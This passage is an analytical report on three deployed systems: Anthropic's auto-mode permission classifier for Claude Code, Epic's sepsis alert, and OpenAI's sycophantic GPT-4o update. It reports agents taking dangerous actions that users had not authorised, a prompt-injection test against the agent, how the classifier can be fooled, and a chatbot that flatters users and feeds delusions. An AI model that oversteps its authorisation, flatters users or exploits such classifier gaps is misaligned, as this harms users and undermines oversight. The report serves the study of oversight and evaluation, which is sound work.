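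Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages do not give the rate of harm across all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had more serious harm per session. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

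### Fatigue, rarity and trust

Lapses like these are older than coding agents. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes how Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British radar operators were missing German submarines. In his experiments, people watching for occasional signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a break or feedback on their performance helped, but urging them to concentrate did not. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Tired watchers may become worse at telling signals from noise, become more reluctant to report what they see, or stop looking.

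A permission prompt waits for an answer, unlike Mackworth's signals, which vanished if nobody noticed them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical scan also stays on the screen until the viewer moves on, so research on rare targets in such images may be a closer match for permission prompts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets become rare, people can still tell them apart from other objects but need more evidence before they answer "present". The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

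A user who approves a command and sees nothing break gets a rough version of that feedback. If it has the same effect as in the laboratory, each harmless approval makes the next one easier.

But rarity alone probably can't explain the testers' results. Miss rates for rare targets typically reach 30% to 40%, according to Caruso and colleagues, while the testers missed 86%. People in search experiments also know what they are looking for and have no other task. The testers were trying to finish coding work, and nobody had told them to look for dangerous commands.

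Sometimes the prompt doesn't give users enough information to judge the request either. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file containing the raw invoices. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks fine. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the original restriction, the agent's earlier steps and the combined consequence, they approved 24%.

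These volunteers saw far more unsafe requests than a programmer would, so their results can't be compared directly with the testers'. Better prompts clearly helped, but they raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. Fifty prompts would take 28 minutes instead of 14. The extra time might be worthwhile for a few important actions, but hardly for every command.

Another likely factor is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% said they were more willing to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its maker. This trust is partly reasonable, since an agent's next request is probably harmless if its last 500 were, but it also means users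 look least closely at the agents that rarely go wrong.

Another way to keep the human check would be to plant fake dangerous requests among the real ones. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that adding known targets and giving feedback on them helped students find rare letters on a screen, but the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. A user trained on fake deletion commands might therefore still overlook a request to publish a confidential file. The planted requests would also add to the number of prompts.

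### How auto mode decides

Auto mode divides actions into three tiers. Claude can read and search files without approval, and can take actions covered by a user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Edits inside the project folder also need no approval, since users can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

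The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot influence it. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reasons through the same material before making a final decision. When an action is blocked, the user normally doesn't get a prompt. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

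Anthropic published the error rates in March. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the full process blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

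In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the permission prompt knows whether they meant to allow that. Anthropic said in March that auto mode could be a step backwards for users who check every action carefully, and in August it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

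Users were already approving 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic launched auto mode in March, but the company kept the mode optional and advised people to use it in isolated environments. By August, Anthropic had the tester study and the comparison of real sessions, and had strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. It also had a commercial reason to change the default, since an agent that asks for permission less often can work for longer. Users at team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes.

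### One dangerous action in 10,000

Suppose agents propose a million actions that would each need approval under the old rule, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous actions and 999,900 harmless ones. If people catch dangerous actions at the testers' rate, and the classifier has the error rates from March, the results are:

| | People approve each action | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
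| Dangerous actions stopped | 14 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 86 | 17 |
| Actions refused in total | about 30,000 | about 4,080 |

The 30,000 figure is based on users' 3% rejection rate. Most of those rejections would be unrelated to danger, since people also refuse actions that are merely unhelpful.

About 4,000 of the 4,080 actions the classifier blocks are harmless, so its precision is only 2%. If a person had to decide on every block, users might soon start clicking through those prompts too. Auto mode mostly avoids this by sending the refusal back to the agent, so a false alarm usually makes the agent try again rather than interrupting someone. On its own, the quick first check would miss only about seven dangerous actions, but it would block 85,000 harmless ones. The second check prevents about 81,000 of those false alarms but lets ten more dangerous actions through.

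If a single user's agent proposes 200 such actions a day, it proposes a dangerous one every 50 working days on average. If the user misses dangerous actions as often as the testers did, one would get through about every 58 working days. With the classifier, one would get through about every 294 working days, or between 167 and 556 given the uncertainty about its miss rate. A user who reliably catches more than 83% of dangerous actions would do better without auto mode, but the tester study suggests that few people catch that many.

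The number of dangerous actions that auto mode lets through also depends on how many actions agents take. If auto mode led agents to take 25% more actions, that number would rise from 17 to 21, still far below the 86 that manual approval lets through now. Agents would have to take about five times as many actions for auto mode to reach 86, or about three times as many if the true miss rate is 30%. Such an increase is possible for agents that can now run for hours without stopping to ask.

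### Extending the default beyond programmers

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. It had used its tests of Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but noted that the data in its August post were "specifically for Claude Code".

Some of that evidence is still relevant. By April, about a fifth of Claude Code sessions were already for writing or data analysis rather than programming. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in outside content could make the agent leak data, commit fraud or steal credentials, which are risks for anyone whose agent reads email or browses the web. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But with all permission checks off, only about 0.09%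 of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models rather than from auto mode.

Evidence about the classifier's ordinary mistakes is harder to apply to other kinds of agents. The March error rates come from Anthropic employees, who mostly know what a coding agent should and shouldn't do. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current code project as trusted, and an agent that manages a calendar or an inbox needs a different boundary. Programmers can also undo many mistakes with version control, but nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it.

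People may also be better at checking everyday actions than shell commands, which would make the old rule harder to beat. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of this overreach, compared with 13.6% for the testers. The plain-language requests may explain the difference, but overreach was also very common, and participants spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions. Because they saw only a few clear prompts, the result doesn't show how people would respond after a thousand.

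In another group, a model reviewed each action first and flagged doubtful ones for the participant to decide. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 35%. It also flagged three of the 11 actions the task required. Participants then approved 46% of the overreach the model flagged. Auto mode would avoid some of these approvals by blocking the action and having the agent look for another way. Whether users would want that depends on the action, since more than 80% of participants in both groups allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight.

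Many users might also prefer to keep the prompts. A third group could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of its overreaching actions, more than either of the other groups. This preference is a reason to let users turn auto mode off, but it doesn't show that the prompts protect them.

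The tester study's design would work for the other apps too. Anthropic could ask volunteers to use an agent with their own email and documents for several weeks, then change the text of one permission prompt to a harmful request, such as sending a private file to the wrong person. It could then run the classifier on the same requests, and on a large sample of harmless ones, to measure whether auto mode protects these users better than their own judgement and how often it blocks harmless requests.

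## The Epic sepsis alert in new hospitals and in the pandemic

Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, which also supplies their patient-record software. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses were getting too many of them. In 2021, university researchers reported that the alert had been missing two-thirds of sepsis cases even before the pandemic. The excess alerts began when the hospital's patients changed, but the alert may have been missing cases since the hospital first turned it on.

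### The score and the threshold

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. One in three people who die in US hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, and doctors are often sure of the diagnosis only in hindsight.

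Epic released the alert in 2018. It uses a logistic regression, which gives a fixed weight to each of many facts in a patient's record, to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI, described the score as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, he said that Michigan's wards used a threshold of 6 and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Taken literally, a score of 6 means that about one in 17 such patients will develop sepsis within six hours. A low threshold can still make sense, because a missed case can be fatal and a needless check takes only a few minutes.

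Epic developed the formula using more than 400,000 hospital stays and visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. More than half of US hospitals and health systems already used Epic's records software, so they could easily add the alert, and federal rules were loose. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients. Hundreds of hospitals thus used an alert based on weights from three health systems, on the assumption that their patients and records were similar enough.

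### Michigan's test on 38,455 hospitalisations

The Michigan researchers took the scores of 27,697 adults who were in hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and checked which of them developed sepsis. They left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. With a threshold of 6, their published totals give these results:

| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
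| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The base rate was 6.6%, which the researchers rounded to 7%. The alert caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, so

precision = 0.33 × 0.066 / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

A nurse or doctor would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, and 6.6% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis. The alert did slightly less than twice as well on both measures.

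The researchers also measured the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet started treatment. The Epic alert flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. It missed 1,709 others with sepsis. Of these, 60% received antibiotics in time, but about 680 got neither an alert nor timely treatment. The alert therefore flagged only about 21% of the patients with sepsis whose treatment was late, hardly more than the 18% of all patients that it flagged.

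Epic said the alert could have helped the same 183 patients, though finding each of them would have meant checking about 38 flagged patients. The company also said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses needed a higher one. It said each health system has to set thresholds for its own staff. But Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the alert would have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed, and the change could not have raised the area under the curve.

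Studies at other hospitals found better results. An Epic spokesperson cited one at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the alert to 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes another, in which patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. A mediocre predictor can help if it prompts staff to look at patients sooner than they otherwise would. But such results depend on how each hospital responds to alerts, so they don't show that the same threshold will work elsewhere.

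### Fewer patients and more alerts

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, tracked the alert through the first weeks of the pandemic. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of each health system's first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that date to three weeks after, the number of hospitalized patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

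These figures are consistent. The hospitals had 65% as many patients, who were 21/9 times as likely to trigger an alert, so the number of alerts should have risen by a factor of about 1.5 (0.65 × 21/9). Using unrounded percentages gives 1.43, which matches the 43% increase.

Cancelled operations alone cannot explain the increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining patients would have produced the same 953 alerts as before, or 14% of the smaller total. The other 410 alerts a day had to come from patients with higher scores. A fixed formula will produce them if more of the patients are seriously ill. Suppose that 30% of seriously ill patients trigger an alert on a given day, compared with 3% of other patients, and that these rates never change:

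| Per day | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients | 2,400 | 4,310 |
| Other patients | 7,760 | 2,320 |
| Alerts for the seriously ill | 720 | 1,293 |
| Alerts for others | 233 | 70 |
| All alerts | 953 | 1,363 |

The two rates are invented, but the totals match the study. A change in a hospital's case mix, the make-up of its patients, can produce the whole surge without any change in the model.

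For a nurse with five patients, the increase would have meant an alert every day instead of every other day, just when those patients also needed more care. Nurses at Michigan reported more alerts than they felt they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Across the 24 hospitals, the number of alerts kept rising, reaching 1,504 a day by the fifth week.

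It is less clear whether the alerts had become less accurate. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that Michigan turned the model off because of "spurious alerting", and that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is a change in P(Y|X), as described in the first section, because the same fever now indicated a different illness. Singh co-authored both that paper and the 24-hospital study, but the study did not check which flagged patients had sepsis, so it cannot confirm this account. More than a quarter of patients who entered hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been for people in danger. If sepsis also became more common, precision could have risen. Wong and colleagues note that accurate alerts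 can still disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, so that response may not suit COVID-19 patients.

The nurses noticed the surge because every extra alert interrupted their work. The larger failure was that two-thirds of sepsis cases had no alert. This emerged only when researchers went back through the records, because a missed case doesn't interrupt anyone. Michigan later turned the alerts back on and used Epic's original model until it switched to a new version in November 2024.

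### Hospitals with sicker patients

The poor results at Michigan have two possible explanations. The model may have worked where Epic developed it but performed worse in hospitals with different patients. Or it may have been poor from the start, and a flaw in Epic's own tests may have hidden the problem.

Other medical models have clearly lost accuracy when they moved to new hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a Chinese system for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot but less than 89% accurate in a trial at several hospitals. A model that predicts how rheumatoid arthritis will progress had an area under the curve of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public hospital.

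There is similar evidence about Epic's model, which researchers ran on more than 800,000 hospital stays and visits at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that it performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the results by hospital. The area under the curve was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in the two where fewer than 5% did. The pattern was less regular in between, with 0.60 at a hospital where 6.5% had sepsis and 0.70 at one where 8.2% did.

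A higher base rate does not by itself lower the area under the curve, because the measure compares a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, however common sepsis is. More likely, the area is lower because patients without sepsis are also very ill in these hospitals. Many have fevers, abnormal blood tests or failing organs for other reasons, which makes them hard to tell apart from patients with sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot work out the alert's precision from its own base rate and another hospital's error rates.

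But none of the nine hospitals reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. This suggests that moving the model to new hospitals was not the whole problem, because at least the hospitals with easier patients should then have come close to Epic's results. The pandemic may have lowered all nine figures, but it doesn't explain Michigan's 0.63, which came from patients treated before it.

### Predictions that came after the doctors' suspicions

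Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or a laboratory test. Singh said Epic had in effect built the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh thought billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

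The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score. An evaluation that includes scores from after the order counts this as a successful prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

A later Michigan study measured how much this matters, using scores from 77,000 adults at the same hospital and varying only which scores it counted. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time with scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture (a test for infection).

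This is the best evidence that the model was poor from the start. The 87% is higher than Epic's own range, so on a generous test the model seems to have worked as well at Michigan as at the hospitals where Epic developed it. It did badly at the task that matters to a nurse, spotting sepsis before anyone suspects it. The comparison with Epic's figures is imperfect because the two evaluations used different definitions of sepsis and different timing. Repeating the strict test at Epic's three original health systems would settle the question. If the model reached about 0.8 there, the move to a new hospital would explain its poor performance after all.

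### The revised model

Epic began developing a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). It released the new version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and started recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. The new definition and the reduced reliance on antibiotic orders address a flaw in the original design, while training on local data addresses the problem of moving a model between hospitals.

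The new version works better than the original. Wong and colleagues tested both on 227,091 stays and visits between August 2023 and March 2025, at four health systems that had trained the new version on their own patients. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the original. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the new version kept most of its accuracy, but the original did not.

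Results from Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, help show how much of the improvement came from local training. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version there without retraining it. When they used each patient's highest score, the area under the curve was 0.86, about as good as at hospitals that had trained the model locally, which suggests that much of the gain came from the better design. When they judged every score separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area under the curve was only 0.62. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found 0.84 on a similar test with a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, also around Boston. Local training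 may therefore matter more for timing alerts than for identifying which patients are at risk. However, the two teams calculated their results differently, and a fair comparison would run both versions on the same patients.

These studies suggest that the original model's main weakness was there from the start, and that moving it to hospitals with sicker patients made its performance worse in some places than in others. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the redesigned version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

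### Thresholds after local training

Even after local training, the model's scores are on different scales at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, Oregon Health & Science University 29, MetroHealth in Cleveland 35, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

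A model can also have a higher area under the curve but lower precision at one site than at another. The area under the curve was 0.92 at MetroHealth and 0.85 in Oregon, yet precision was 20% at MetroHealth and 26% in Oregon. MetroHealth's precision was lower because its base rate of sepsis was lower. After the researchers' exclusions, 1.8% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% of Oregon's.

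A hospital also can't judge the alert by precision alone. At Mass General Brigham, the new version with a threshold of 9 flagged 21% of stays and visits, with a precision of 11%. The original model at Michigan flagged 18% with a precision of 12%, so staff would have found the two alerts about equally annoying. But the new version caught 82% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for the original. Part of that difference may come from how sepsis was defined and from the many emergency visits in Mass General Brigham's data that didn't lead to a hospital stay.

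One threshold may not suit even a whole hospital. For patients admitted through Mass General Brigham's emergency departments, a threshold of 18, rather than 9, best balanced missed cases against false alarms. The model also distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it better in the emergency department than on the wards, and better on the wards than in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill.

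The share of cases a threshold catches also depends on which cases the evaluation includes. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share Michigan's threshold caught from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may have recognised many of them without an alert, since they were already seriously ill when they arrived.

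Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. At two of the four health systems, staff would have had to handle at least 26 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing some of these alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and muting then hides the alert that would have come at the right time.

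### Testing the alert on a hospital's own patients

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals consider validating a model locally by running it silently before showing its scores to clinicians. Mass General Brigham did this for more than five months in 2024. It trained the new version on about 250,000 past stays and visits, had it score new patients every 15 minutes, and then compared the scores with the patients' records. Clinicians didn't see the scores, so the scores could not influence who received antibiotics or a diagnosis.

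The hospital also had to decide what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tried three standard definitions, and the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. Precision was 11% under the definition Epic had used for training but 6% to 7% under the other two. A hospital that wants to improve its official quality scores could therefore judge the alert differently from one that wants to treat patients earlier.

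Such a test takes much longer at a small hospital. A hospital needs roughly 1,000 flagged patients to measure a precision of about 12% to within two percentage points. Michigan's original alert flagged about 22 patients a day, so its test would take six or seven weeks. A hospital a tenth of that size would need about 15 months, and its mix of patients might change in that time. Small hospitals could pool their results, but only if their patients are similar, which is the assumption they need to test.

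## ChatGPT's launch tests and the people who came to use it for personal advice

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had passed every test that could have stopped its release. Unlike the many hospitals that turned on Epic's sepsis alert without trying it on their own patients, OpenAI had tried the update on some of its own users, and they liked it.

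### What could stop a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's release checks at the time. Staff ran offline evaluations, which used prepared prompts to score a model on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In-house experts talked to each new model, a step they called a "vibe check". If a model still looked promising after the safety tests, the company ran an A/B test, which compares how different users react to different versions.

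Of these checks, only the safety tests could formally block a launch, and they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it measured hallucination (made-up facts) and deception mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

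The operating assumption was that most of the danger would come from people who wanted something harmful from the model. But someone who believes strangers are spying on them, and asks whether they are right to be afraid, is not trying to misuse the model.

### How the update passed

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

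Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. In an A/B test of these, users preferred a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI says it had not explicitly asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and that some of them could say only that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the good test results over these impressions. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought this was the biggest mistake.

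The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more worrying behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse. On Sunday night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

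That version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to return to an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT's default model remained too agreeable until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

### A use that OpenAI says it had not expected

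OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn’t see as much even a year ago". Some were existing users who had found a new use for it. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, signed up in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. He died by suicide in April.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the tone team's objection could have stopped HH. The company also added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback, and said it would announce even small updates.

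But the risk was not new to OpenAI. In 2020, its staff debated whether to let Replika, an app for making AI friends, use its technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the underlying model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

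In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. But it does mean that daily return visits are a doubtful sign that a new version is good for its users. OpenAI could reasonably say that personal advice had become much more common within a year, but it already had reason to test for the dangers.

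### Fifteen people in a trial of 10,000

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users were in serious distress. In a given week, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

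OpenAI described its April trial only as small. If 10,000 people had used the new version for a week, and the October rates applied to them, about 15 would have shown signs of suicidal planning and seven of psychosis or mania. If half of users approve of the old version and OpenAI compares two groups of 10,000, chance alone typically makes their approval rates differ by about 0.7 percentage points. If the new version turned all 22 vulnerable users from approval to disapproval, its approval rate would fall by 0.22 points, too little to distinguish from chance. OpenAI would need about 410,000 people in each group for a drop of that size to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

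Even that calculation is optimistic, because some of these users may have liked the flattering version most. In March, people had written to Altman to say that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. In a larger trial, their enthusiasm would have counted in favour of the update.

OpenAI could instead have examined the replies to vulnerable users directly, but 15 people is a small sample for that too. Suppose the old version answered one of 15 people badly and the new one answered five of 15 badly. Even if the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Testers need to seek out such conversations before a launch, because a random sample of users contains too few.

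OpenAI warned that these estimates could change materially as its methods improved, and that a detector for something so rare may flag more healthy people than ill ones. The company gave no error rates for its detector, so the ones used here are invented. If the detector caught 80% of people with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, a measured rate of 0.07% would mean a true rate of about 0.025%, or 200,000 people. If it caught only half and wrongly flagged no one, the true rate would be 0.14%, or 1.1 million people.

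The figures also count people who show signs in one week, not diagnoses or everyone affected over a year. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. A trial of 10,000 people would include 500 to 1,500 who are prone to it. The size of the trial would therefore have mattered less than the fact that OpenAI measured approval and return visits instead of checking whether the model encouraged delusions.

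### Training error or outdated tests

User growth may have had little to do with the sycophancy in the April update. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A model trained that way would flatter 10,000 people as readily as the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week at the time. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry and that fully fixing it would require substantial changes to how companies train models. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a company didn't need hundreds of millions of users to see the danger.

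This convincingly explains the flattery but leaves out much of the harm. Altman received the strange emails before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died, and the problems continued for months after the rollback. For much of that time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress. Withdrawing one update could not fix that gap in monitoring.

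Volume and new uses also had different effects. Volume made the consequences far larger, since a deployment of 500 million would have included about 50,000 vulnerable people for each one in a trial of 10,000. But the problem would have existed at a smaller scale too. At the same rates, about 1,500 people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning even with only a million weekly users. The use of ChatGPT for personal advice did more to make the tests inadequate. When people mostly asked for help with code and essays, an overly agreeable answer was usually just annoying, and tests that concentrated on malicious users missed less of the danger.

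OpenAI could test whether training or growth was the main cause by comparing the share of distressed users who received bad replies in 2024 and 2025. If that share jumped with the spring updates, the main cause was training. It was growth if the share stayed the same while the number of such conversations multiplied. Until someone makes that comparison, the most likely explanation is that a training error produced the flattery and that tests designed for an earlier mix of uses didn't detect it.

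### Safeguards in long conversations

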